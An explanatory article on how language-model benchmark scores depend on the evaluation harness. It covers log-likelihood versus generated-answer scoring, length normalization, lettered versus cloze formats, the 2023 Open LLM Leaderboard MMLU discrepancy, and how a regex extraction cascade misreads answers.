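# Answer extraction and output format in automated scoring of language-model benchmarks

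## How a benchmark score is produced

A language-model benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to measure how well a model performs. The result, usually a percentage, depends on both the model and the evaluation harness, the software that prompts the model with the questions, reads its answers and computes the score. Two harnesses can give the same model different scores on the same questions, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* documented in 2023 for three implementations of a single test.

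*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. The paper estimated expert-level performance at about 89.8%, based partly on educated guesses. Much smaller models have since come close to that level. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports 89% for Qwen3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, on a variant of the test called MMLU-Redux.

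The four options let a program score an answer by checking a letter. Without them, the program would have to recognize a correct answer however it was phrased, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best automatic tools for judging whether two phrasings mean the same thing are the models under test. The scoring procedure must still turn the model's output into a letter, and many scoring errors can arise in that step.

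### What a language model returns

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters depending on the model. Given the tokens x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

p(xₙ | x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To produce text, the software that runs the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. It may always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps.

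An evaluation harness can get a model's answer in two ways. In log-likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing, and the harness picks the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability. In generative scoring, the model writes a response, and the harness extracts the answer from the text.

Which scoring method suits a model depends on its training. A base model has only learned to predict the next token in text. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) describes such a model as a "pure next-token predictor" that may not follow the answer format shown in its prompt. Biderman and colleagues consider log-likelihood scoring useful for base models and weak models because it can rank them even when they generate poor text.

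Developers turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on example conversations, after which it answers requests directly. A reasoning model writes out a chain of reasoning before its final answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training both kinds from the same base checkpoint and data mix. The developers removed any reasoning from the training conversations for the direct-answer variant and excluded conversations without reasoning for the thinking variant.

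On MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 1,595 reasoning tokens per response, whereas the original MMLU method needs only the probabilities for a single token. Developers often change the harness along with the model. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) evaluated the Ouro base models on MMLU with log-likelihood scoring in a public harness, but evaluated the Ouro reasoning models on their benchmarks in an in-house harness with a model grader, a second language model that judges the answers. A comparison between a base model and a reasoning model from the same family can therefore reflect differences between harnesses as well as between models.

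### One question, five stages

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, write the score of a model as a chain of functions, each applied to the output of the one inside it:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

S(m) is the score of model m. D stands for the dataset, P for the prompt specification, I for inference (running the model), E for extraction and scoring, and A for aggregation. A single MMLU question can illustrate all five.

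**Dataset (D).** The question comes from the subject US foreign policy: "How did the 2008 financial crisis affect America's international reputation?" The options are damaged support for the American model of political economy (A), anger at the United States for exaggerating the crisis (B), more support for American leadership under Obama (C) and less use of the dollar around the world (D). The dataset also holds the key, A. If the key were wrong, the error would carry through every later stage into the score.

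**Prompt (P).** The harness turns this record into a string. In the original MMLU format, the string starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about the subject, followed by up to five worked examples with their answers, then the question, its lettered options and the word "Answer:". The examples show the model how its continuation should look. Other harnesses put "Question:" before the question or "Choices:" before the options. For an instruction-tuned model, P usually also includes a chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a bare question-and-answer prompt for base models and instructed reasoning models to work step by step and put the final answer in a box.

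**Inference (I).** The harness sends the string to the model. Under log-likelihood scoring, it collects token probabilities, for example 0.41 for "A", 0.22 for "B", 0.09 for "C" and 0.05 for "D", with the remaining 0.23 spread across other tokens. Under generative scoring, it collects a response, perhaps a sentence of explanation followed by "so the answer is A". That response depends on settings such as the choice between greedy decoding and sampling, the maximum number of tokens, and any stop sequence, a string that ends the generation when it appears.

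**Extraction and scoring (E).** With the probabilities above, the harness picks A because its probability, 0.41, is the largest of the four. With a written response, the harness needs an extractor, a rule or program that finds the final answer. This is often a regular expression (a search pattern for text), such as "answer is" followed by a letter. The harness then compares the extracted A with the key and records a 1. Stanford's harness HELM extracts answers from written responses in this way. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, the model generates the answer choice and HELM publishes the raw prompts and predictions.

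E also contains the denominator rule, which sets how the harness counts unreadable responses, meaning those in which the extractor finds no answer. A model with 80 correct answers, 10 wrong answers and 10 unreadable responses scores 80% if the harness counts the unreadable responses as wrong and 88.9% if it drops them from the total.

**Aggregation (A).** The harness combines the ones and zeros into a percentage, either by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of questions or by averaging the percentages for each of the 57 subjects. Biderman and colleagues note that the official MMLU script averages over questions and that the choice changes results by several percentage points. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analysed data in which the subjects ranged from 91 to 1,534 questions, so averaging over subjects gives a question in the smallest subject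 about 17 times the weight of one in the largest.

MMLU's test set has 14,079 questions, so one correct answer adds about 0.007 percentage points to the average over questions. A fault in the harness usually has a larger effect, because the same prompt format and extractor apply to thousands of questions.

### Ability, response and record

The final percentage tends to obscure the differences between what the model can do, what its response states, and what the scorer (the part of the harness that carries out stage E) records. Evaluators infer ability because they can't observe it directly. A careful reader can usually determine what a response states. The scorer records a 1 or a 0 in a file.

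Suppose a model answers the question about the financial crisis by writing that the crisis hurt the standing of American-style capitalism, without giving a letter. The answer is right, but an extractor that looks only for a letter finds nothing, and the scorer records a 0. This is a scoring error. For a whole benchmark, scoring error is the difference between the measured score and the score that a correct reading of the same responses would give.

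Suppose the model reasons at length and reaches its token limit before it names an option. The scorer again records a 0, correctly this time, because the response states no answer. The model may still have been able to answer, but no improvement to the extractor would show that. Berriche and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which Llama-3.3 was asked to match a software vulnerability to its type in a standard catalogue. The model named the correct type early in its response, then went back and forth between other types and never settled on one. The grader recorded that there was no answer. The model arguably knew the correct type, but it is hard to call the grader wrong.

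Scoring errors can also give a model credit for a wrong answer. If the correct answer is A and a response settles on C, a poorly written extractor may pick up an "A" from an earlier sentence and score the response 1. A model that guesses A without understanding the subject also gets a 1, but this is not a scoring error.

Published data often include only the score for each question. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* uses an archive of Hugging Face's leaderboard that covers 4,272 models and 13,232 questions after cleaning, and each entry records only whether the model's answer was marked correct. A 0 in such data could mean that the model didn't know the answer, that its response was cut off, or that the scorer failed to extract a correct answer. Biderman and colleagues warn that, in generative scoring, it is difficult to separate compliance with the format from correctness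 without the extraction code and the model's outputs.

### Re-scoring and re-generation

Evaluators who suspect a fault in the harness can change one part and measure how much the score changes. How they should interpret the difference depends on which stage of the pipeline they changed.

Write R for the stored responses, so that R = I(m, P(D)) and the score is A(E(R)). Re-scoring applies a different extractor or matching rule, E′, to the same responses. The change in the score is

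A(E′(R)) − A(E(R))

Both scores are computed from exactly the same model responses, and everything else except the rule is also the same, so the difference between the scores is exactly the effect of the rule on those responses. The comparison requires no new model runs, and anyone who has the responses can repeat it. It does not show which rule extracts answers correctly. Someone has to read the responses on which the rules disagree to determine that.

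Re-generation changes something earlier, such as the prompt or the token limit, and produces new responses R′. The score can now move for two reasons. Let C(R) be the score that a correct reading of R would give, and let e(R) be the scoring error, so that the measured score is C(R) + e(R). The change in the measured score is then

[C(R′) − C(R)] + [e(R′) − e(R)]

The first bracket is the change in what the model's responses state, and the second is the change in how accurately the harness reads them. For example, a new prompt might raise a score from 62% to 73%. If a correct reading would have given 70% before and 73% after, only 3 of the 11 points come from better answers. The other 8 come from responses that are easier for the extractor to read. This split cannot be calculated from the two measured scores alone.

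Re-generation is also harder to repeat. Sampling produces different text on each run, and Berriche and colleagues add that a company can change the model behind an online service without changing the model's name.

Comparing log-likelihood with generative scoring fits neither description, because log-likelihood scoring produces no text to hold fixed. Berriche and colleagues treat it separately as "paired evaluation", in which the same questions go through two interfaces. The two methods can give very different scores. On the 100 computer-security questions in MMLU, Qwen3.6 scored 57.0% with generative scoring and 80.0% with log-likelihood scoring.

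### Threshold claims

A difference of a few points matters little in a casual comparison of models, but it matters more when a decision depends on whether a model's capability has passed a set level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes dangerous-capability thresholds as levels that would pose severe risks if unmitigated, in areas such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A threshold claim is a statement that a model has reached such a level (a rule-in claim) or has not (a rule-out claim).

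Developers make these claims because their own safeguards depend on them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in each of which reaching a capability threshold triggers stronger security and deployment controls. A rule-out claim gives the developer grounds to release a model without those extra controls. The thresholds are provisional. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that presented them as the company's current understanding of the most pressing catastrophic risks and allowed for others.

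Governments also want early notice that a model is approaching a threshold, so that regulators have time to prepare for incidents. Some of their rules use training computation as a proxy for capability instead of testing it directly. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This measure requires no answer extractor, but it doesn't show what the model can do. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists benchmark performance, computation and parameter count as possible bases for a threshold, and advises policymakers not to treat any of them as complete assurance.

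When a benchmark does supply the evidence, a rule-out claim of the form "S(m) is below the threshold score" depends on the whole pipeline (P, I, E and A) as much as on m. If the extractor misses enough correct answers, the claim can be true even though the model's responses, read correctly, would put it above the threshold.

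## Scoring by option probabilities

Log-likelihood scoring doesn't require the harness to interpret generated text, which seems to avoid most of the trouble of reading a model's answer. The harness's designers must still choose which string stands for each option, how to compare strings of different lengths, and whether to list the options in the prompt. Harnesses differ on all of these, and the choice can change a model's score by more than 20 points.

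### The formulas

To score an answer option a with tokens a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, the harness appends it to the prompt q, runs the model once and reads off the probability of each option token given everything before it. It repeats this for the other options and compares the results.

The shortest version scores only the option's letter, ℓ:

log p(ℓ | q)

When the harness compares the probabilities of the option letters, the prompt has to list the options, since the letters mean nothing without them. *PalmX 2025* (2025), a competition on Arabic and Islamic culture, used this method because the length of the options can't bias a comparison between single letters. The harness must look up the right token, because most tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter after a space as a different token from the same letter at the start of a line. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues,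 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating base models, puts a space before every letter in the list of options so that it matches the token the model would produce as its answer.

Other versions score the full text of the option. The basic one adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

L(a) = log p(a | q) = Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | q, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

A log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token lowers the total or at best leaves it unchanged, and the rule tends to favour short options. Many harnesses therefore divide by the length of the option, either in tokens (k) or in bytes (b):

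L(a) / k  or  L(a) / b

Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Metrics* that two models can assign the same total probability to an option and still get different per-token scores, because their tokenizers split it into different numbers of tokens. Dividing by the number of bytes, which equals the number of characters in plain English text, removes this problem. The harness maintained by EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, reports the plain-sum result as "acc" and the length-normalized result as "acc_norm".

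A further correction takes account of how likely the option was before the model saw the question:

log p(a | q) − log p(a | u)

where u is a bare prompt such as "Answer:". Gu and colleagues call this PMI normalization, after pointwise mutual information. It helps an option with unusual wording, which would otherwise lose to a more common phrase whatever the question was. It also costs an extra run of the model for each option.

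Suppose option A has two tokens with a log-probability of −1.0 each, and option B has five tokens with −0.6 each. A has the higher sum, but B has the higher mean per token, so the two rules choose different answers. To apply the other two rules, suppose that A has 16 characters and B has 15, and that without the question, A has a total log-probability of −2.5 and B has −6.0.

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Pick |
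|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.0 | −3.0 | A |
| Mean per token | −1.0 | −0.6 | B |
| Mean per character | −0.125 | −0.2 | A |
| Corrected for prior probability | 0.5 | 3.0 | B |

All four rows use the same model, question and probabilities. B wins in the last row because adding the question makes B about 20 times as likely but A less than twice as likely.

These differences add up over a whole benchmark. Pimentel and colleagues scored Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta, on four benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt. The benchmarks included HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene; MedQA, which consists of medical board exam questions; and OpenBookQA, which tests science knowledge combined with common sense.

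| Rule | HellaSwag | MedQA | MMLU | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 64.8% | 50.8% | 65.8% | 65.4% |
| Mean per token | 82.8% | 47.1% | 62.8% | 63.6% |
| Mean per byte | 83.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% | 60.6% |

Dividing by length raises HellaSwag scores by up to 19 points and lowers scores on the other three benchmarks. It can also change the measured gap between two models. On OpenBookQA, Llama2-70B leads Mistral-7B by 11.4 points under the sum and by 3.6 points under the mean per byte.

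Option length explains part of this. Pimentel and colleagues found that when Mistral-7B got HellaSwag questions wrong under the sum, it tended to choose short options. Dividing the sum by the option's length in bytes clearly reduced this bias, but on MedQA it seemed to create a bias where the sum had none.

Averages can also favour long options. A model predicts later tokens more easily because it has more context for them, so the mean log-probability tends to rise with length. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025, revised 2026), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues found this pattern on HellaSwag using per-token means. Llama 3.2 1B answered 72% of questions correctly when the right option was the longest and 59% when it wasn't.

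They then deleted the question text and scored the options alone. On average across ten models, about 68% of predictions stayed the same. Gemma 3 12B scored 79.2% with the question and 64.6% without it, on a test where guessing gives 25%. Much of this is due to HellaSwag, whose wrong options come from an early language model and often contain obvious nonsense. But the result also shows how much of an option's score can come from its own wording. The correction for prior probability is meant to subtract that part, while averaging per token or per character leaves it in.

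The best rule varies by benchmark. Gu and colleagues compared four rules (the sum, the means per token and per character, and the PMI correction) on 15 base models, then chose one for each benchmark. They used the PMI correction for three benchmarks with unusual answer phrases, such as "Whirlpool bath" instead of the more likely "Bathtub", and the mean per character for five others, including HellaSwag and MMLU. On average, their choices scored within about one point of the best rule for each model. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they used the plain sum. The mean per character raised some models' scores slightly on BoolQ, but only because "yes" is one character longer than "no".

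### The Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores there than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard ran EleutherAI's harness, while Meta had adapted the code published by MMLU's creators. To find the cause, Hugging Face ran eight models through both implementations and Stanford's HELM.

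All three implementations used nearly the same prompt, with five worked examples before the question. The original and HELM opened with a line naming the subject, which EleutherAI's version left out. The labels around the question and options also varied slightly.

The rules for choosing an answer differed much more. The original code compared only the probabilities of the four letters. HELM took the most probable token in the whole vocabulary and gave credit only if it was the correct letter. Hugging Face illustrated the difference with a model whose most likely next word is "Zygote". HELM marks that answer wrong, but the original code still gives a point if the correct letter ranks first among the four. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of full answers, each containing the letter and the option's text.

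| Model | HELM | EleutherAI harness | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.637 | 0.488 | 0.636 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.583 | 0.457 | 0.584 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.571 | 0.527 | 0.558 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.471 | 0.377 | 0.470 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.339 | 0.342 | 0.351 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.278 | 0.350 | 0.254 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 0.275 | 0.340 | 0.269 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.256 | 0.333 | 0.262 |

Under EleutherAI's rule, LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points and Falcon-40B lost only about 3 to 4, which put Falcon-40B ahead even though it was well behind under the other two rules. Anyone choosing between them from the leaderboard's MMLU column would have picked Falcon-40B, which Meta's method ranked lower.

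Weak models, by contrast, did better when the harness scored full answers. GPT-NeoX-20B was close to chance when it had to produce or rank letters, and scored 7 to 8 points higher under EleutherAI's rule. The rule therefore narrowed the spread between models. The gap between LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-65B was about 30 points in HELM and 15 in EleutherAI's harness.

The score for a full answer splits into two parts:

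log p(letter and text | q) = log p(letter | q) + log p(text | q, letter)

The original code compared options by the first part. The second part depends on how predictable the option's wording is given the letter, and it can outweigh the first. A model that strongly prefers the correct letter can therefore be marked wrong because another option has shorter or more common wording.

HELM and the original code agreed closely, which suggests that five worked examples were enough to make these models start their answers with a letter. HELM still gave the higher score for five of the eight models, by up to 2.4 points. The answer rule alone can't explain this, because if the correct letter is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, it is also the most probable of the four letters, so with identical prompts HELM could never score higher. The small differences between the prompts are a likely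 cause.

Volunteers then rewrote the MMLU task in EleutherAI's harness to follow the original code and reproduce its numbers, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models on its leaderboard. Hugging Face noted that limiting the choice to four letters, as the original rule does, may help weak models too much, since some of them would otherwise have written something else. It did not claim that the original rule was the right one.

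Similar confusion arose with other benchmarks. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, Llama2-13B scored 59.4% and Llama3-8B scored 60.2%, so the newer model looked barely better. In Meta's documentation for Llama 3, the same models scored 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources described the test as ARC-Challenge with 25 worked examples, but Hugging Face scored the text of each answer without listing the options, while Meta listed the options and scored their letters.

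### Lettered options and cloze scoring

Cloze scoring leaves the options out of the prompt, which turns the question into a fill-in-the-blank task. One ARC question asks what the Earth's core mainly consists of, with basalt, iron, magma and quartz as the options. In the lettered format, the prompt lists all four and the harness scores "A", "B", "C" and "D". In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question and the word "Answer:". The harness then uses one of the full-text formulas to score "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" separately, so the options never appear together in the model's input.

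Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 10 benchmarks in both formats. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest models scored close to random guessing with lettered options but clearly above it with cloze scoring. The strong models scored higher with lettered options. Llama3-70B, for example, scored 93.7% with lettered options and 69.0% with cloze scoring.

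The likely reason is that lettered options test two skills at once, recalling the answer and producing the letter that matches it. A base model learns to continue ordinary text, in which a question is followed by its answer much more often than by a bare "B". Cloze scoring needs only the first skill, so it can detect knowledge in a model that hasn't yet learned the lettered format.

Gu and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-7B-0424, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, from different points in its training. Its cloze score on MMLU rose early, while its score with lettered options stayed at the level of guessing. After about 400 billion training tokens, the lettered score began to climb, and it ended well above the cloze score, which had levelled off. Much of this jump came from the model learning to answer by letter, so the lettered scores alone could give the false impression that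 it had suddenly acquired a lot of knowledge.

The choice of format can inflate reported progress between two models. The institute announced OLMo-7B-0424 with a 24-point improvement on MMLU. When Gu and colleagues gave each model its better format, the earlier OLMo-7B scored 40.5% with cloze scoring and the new model scored 54.4% with lettered options, a gain of about 14 points. Some of the announced improvement probably came from the older model's inability to use letters.

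The cloze format also has limits for strong models, because the model doesn't see the options together. An option such as "none of the above" makes sense only next to the others, and a question that begins "Which of the following" requires a comparison the model can't make. An option can also be a good answer to the question as worded and still be worse than another on the list.

Size and training are not the whole explanation, however. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the formats on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, without worked examples, and found that the better format depended heavily on the benchmark. These are their averages over all the models:

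| Benchmark | Lettered options | Cloze scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |

In the three benchmarks that favour cloze scoring, the model has to continue or complete a text, which is close to what it did in training. The others require it to compare options. Providing up to ten worked examples narrowed the gaps but didn't close them. Robinson and Wingate had earlier attributed the success of lettered options to a model's ability to bind symbols to their meanings. Lee and colleagues object that this can't account for HellaSwag, where cloze scoring gives better results even for models that bind symbols well. The results of Gu and colleagues fit that objection. Even Llama3-70B, which did better with letters on eight of their ten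 benchmarks, scored higher with cloze scoring on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier to choose a format for each question. The classifier raised accuracy substantially, while rules based on human judgments about the wording often lowered accuracy. But the classifier's inputs include the index of the correct answer as well as the question and its options. A model being tested isn't given that index, so the higher scores may come partly from the answer key.

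A simpler policy is to run both formats and report the better result, as Gu and colleagues recommend. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later generation of the Allen Institute's models, follows this policy for multiple-choice tests of base models. It lets one table cover weak and strong models without penalizing either for the format. But two scores in the same column can then come from different tasks, so readers need to know which format produced each score. Taking the higher of two results also adds a small upward bias when both are close to chance.

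### Probabilities and written answers

Users of a chat model see the text it writes but not its probabilities. Two studies from 2024 tested whether instruction-tuned models' written answers agree with their option probabilities, which is a separate question from which scoring formula is best.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six models from the Llama2 and Mistral families on questions from MMLU and OpinionQA, a set of survey questions about public issues. They presented each question ten times with the options in different orders and recorded which option letter had the highest probability as the first token of the response. They also let the model write its answer and used a second language model, trained on answers they had labelled by hand, to identify the option it chose. On OpinionQA, this classifier agreed with human labels 99% of the time, compared with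 55% for simple string matching.

On the survey questions, Llama2-7B's first token disagreed with its written answer in up to 66.2% of cases. Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, reduced the disagreement for most models but did not remove it. Adding an example of the format that ended in "Answer: C" backfired. Llama2-70B then had "C" as its most probable letter about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

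*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the MMLU comparison to Google's Gemma-7B. The table combines the two papers' MMLU results. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two methods pick different options.

| Model | Mismatch rate | First token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% or 43.1% |
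| Llama2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama2-70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Every model scored higher on its written answers than on first-token scoring. Gemma-7B's score rose by 20.6 points, from barely above chance to half the questions answered correctly. Llama2-7B has two scores for written answers because the papers report different values, although they report the same first-token score.

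The two methods can produce similar accuracy scores even when they often pick different options. Only questions on which their picks differ can change the score, so the difference in accuracy cannot exceed the mismatch rate, and it is usually much smaller. For Llama2-7B, the methods disagreed on about half the questions, but the scores differed by only 6 to 8 points because, on the remaining mismatched questions, both picks were wrong or the gains and losses cancelled out.

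The mismatch is easier to understand with the probability of a written answer in full. Let r be any text that the model might write before it names an option. The probability that its response settles on the option with letter ℓ is then

p(ℓ | q) + Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(ℓ | q, r)

First-token scoring compares only p(ℓ | q), the probability that the response starts with the letter ℓ. If a model nearly always starts with an option letter, the sum over r is tiny and the methods agree. If it nearly always starts with something else, first-token scoring ranks the options by the small probability that remains. Suppose the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.90, "C" with probability 0.04 and "A" with probability 0.02. The harness records C, even if the model would almost always write "Sure! The answer is A".

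Models differ in how they begin their responses. In *Look at the Text*, Wang and colleagues found that Llama2 models always began with a space token and that Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". They therefore read the option probabilities at the second token for Llama2 and the third for Gemma. This made the answers chosen by probability slightly more stable across changes to the question, but the written answers were still more stable.

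Refusals create a different sort of mismatch. Llama2-7B declined to answer about half of the survey questions and every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. Its written answers scored zero on that subject, but first-token scoring still ranked the four option letters and gave the model credit on some questions. Neither score is an error, because the written-answer score describes what a user would get, while the first-token score gives some indication of what the model might answer if it didn't refuse.

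When a model reasons before answering, scoring by first-token probabilities and scoring the written answer measure different things. The first-token probabilities show which option the model gives the highest probability before any reasoning. On a question that takes several steps, that option can be close to a guess even when the written answer is reliably correct. Reading the probabilities after the reasoning doesn't help much, because the harness must still generate the reasoning and find where the answer begins.

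In more recent results, the gap varies widely between models. On cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a median of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9 across eight models. On HellaSwag, figures from Chizhov and colleagues imply that Qwen 2.5 32B scored about 84% by likelihood and 92% with written answers, while OLMo 2 32B scored about 87% and 86%. Only the written-answer prompts listed the options, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring method.

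A model may assign a high probability to a correct answer that it would fail to produce. *Speculative Refinement* (2026) tested LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The number of passes strongly affects the quality of LLaDA's output but not its likelihood score, because the harness calculates that score in a single pass. The score therefore can't show whether the model is running with enough passes to write a usable answer.

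### Where likelihood scoring still makes sense

These results are evidence against using first-token probabilities to predict what a chat model will tell users. They are much weaker evidence against likelihood scoring for base models, the use evaluators mostly designed it for. Base models often write text too poor to score, and small models have a similar problem. Chizhov and colleagues asked for written answers only from models with about 32 billion parameters, because those were more likely to follow the format.

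Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) give three further reasons for this method in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, a benchmark of 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions. It needs no extractor, so it can't miss a correct answer that a model has put inside a sentence. Every question gets an answer, so there are no unreadable responses to count or drop. It also involves no sampling, so repeated runs should give the same score. However, Gu and colleagues note that changes in hardware or in the number of questions processed together can alter the arithmetic slightly and flip an answer when two options are almost tied.

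Avoiding the extractor doesn't make the score valid, because the option with the highest probability may not be the one the model would give.

Another reason to use it is that it takes less compute. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) compared three versions of the same benchmarks. Written answers need one run of the model per token, and multiple-choice scoring needs one per option. The third version needs only one run per question, because it scores only the correct answers and adds up their log-probabilities over the whole benchmark. That total doesn't show how many questions the model would get right, but the paper proposes it as a faster substitute for the other two.

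Some researchers use likelihood scoring to check their results from generated text. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) ran both methods on Llama 3.1 8B because written answers are noisy and depend heavily on the exact prompt. Likelihood scores also change when the prompt is reworded, so agreement between the methods is more informative than either result alone.

The main practical obstacle is that many companies offer their models only through an online interface (an API) that doesn't return the necessary probabilities. Mai and Liang explained in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) that HELM had moved to generated letters for this reason. The change brought back the difficulties of written answers. Claude 3 replied to the standard prompt in full sentences, so they added an instruction to answer with only a single letter. All eight closed models in their comparison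 scored 1.4 to 5.0 points lower than their developers had reported, while nearly all the open models came within 2 points of their reported scores. Prompts and model versions may explain much of that difference, but outsiders could not check the developers' setups.

Researchers who compare open and closed models often use both methods. Raimondi and colleagues scored open models by the mean log-probability per token of each option. They told the closed models to reply with only a number inside a tag and counted any other reply as wrong, so only the closed models could lose points for format. The best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, scored 89.4%, compared with 90.6% for GPT-5 and 90.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the paper concludes that it is approaching the closed systems. The gaps of 1.2 and 1.5 points are smaller than the 2.8 points by which the scoring method alone typically changed a model's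 score in the cybersecurity audit.

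## Extracting the answer from generated text

An extractor can fail by returning nothing when a response contains an answer, or by returning text that the model did not give as its answer. Researchers can study both failures by re-scoring stored responses.

Many extractors try several regular expressions in a fixed order and keep the result of the first one that matches.

### A regex cascade, step by step

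Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, print a complete cascade. Their study compared the web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the APIs for the same models on nine benchmarks. For five multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the cascade looks for these patterns in order and ignores capitalization:

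1. "correct answer" or "answer", then colons or spaces, then a letter
2. a check-mark emoji and "answer", then colons or spaces, then a letter
3. "the answer is", then spaces, then a letter
4. a letter and a closing parenthesis, alone on a line
5. a letter and a period at the start of a line

If none of them matches, the program turns to a last fallback:

`(?:answer|correct)[:\s]+([a-z])`

The first part accepts either of the two words. The middle part, `[:\s]+`, matches one or more colons or spaces, and `([a-z])` captures the single letter that follows. The program collects every match in the response and returns the letter from the last one.

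The table applies the cascade to invented responses to the MMLU question about the 2008 financial crisis, whose key is A.

| Response | Pattern that matches | Letter returned |
|---|---|---|
| `Answer: A` | 1 | A |
| `A. It damaged support for the American model.` | 5 | A |
| `Answer: **A**` | none | none |
| `Option A is correct because the crisis hurt the American model.` | fallback | B |
| `The answer is A.` | 1 | I |
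| `The answer cannot be B. Answer: A` | 1 | C |

All six responses give the right answer, but the cascade reads only the first two correctly.

No answer is extracted from the third response. The asterisks put the letter in bold in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. Pattern 1 and the fallback allow only colons and spaces between "Answer" and the letter, so the first asterisk prevents both from matching. The other patterns require text that the response doesn't contain.

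The fourth response produces a false match. It doesn't contain the word "answer", and no line starts with a single letter and a period or parenthesis, so all five patterns fail. The fallback then matches "correct", a space and the "b" of "because", so it returns B and the scorer marks a right answer wrong. If the key had been B, this error would have given the model credit for a wrong answer.

In the fifth response, pattern 1 captures the "i" of "is", so the cascade stops before reaching pattern 3, which is meant for this exact phrase. "I" isn't a valid option on MMLU, so the response is unreadable. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions for which the study accepts letters from A to I, the scorer would treat it as a valid choice. In the last response, the "c" of "cannot" becomes the answer C.

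These readings follow from the patterns alone. Wang and colleagues do not report how often such cases occurred.

Requiring a word boundary after the captured letter would fix the last two rows and turn the false hit in the fourth row into a miss. It would not help with a response like "The answer is a loss of support", because "a" is also an English word. Accepting only capital letters would solve that problem but miss answers written as "answer: a".

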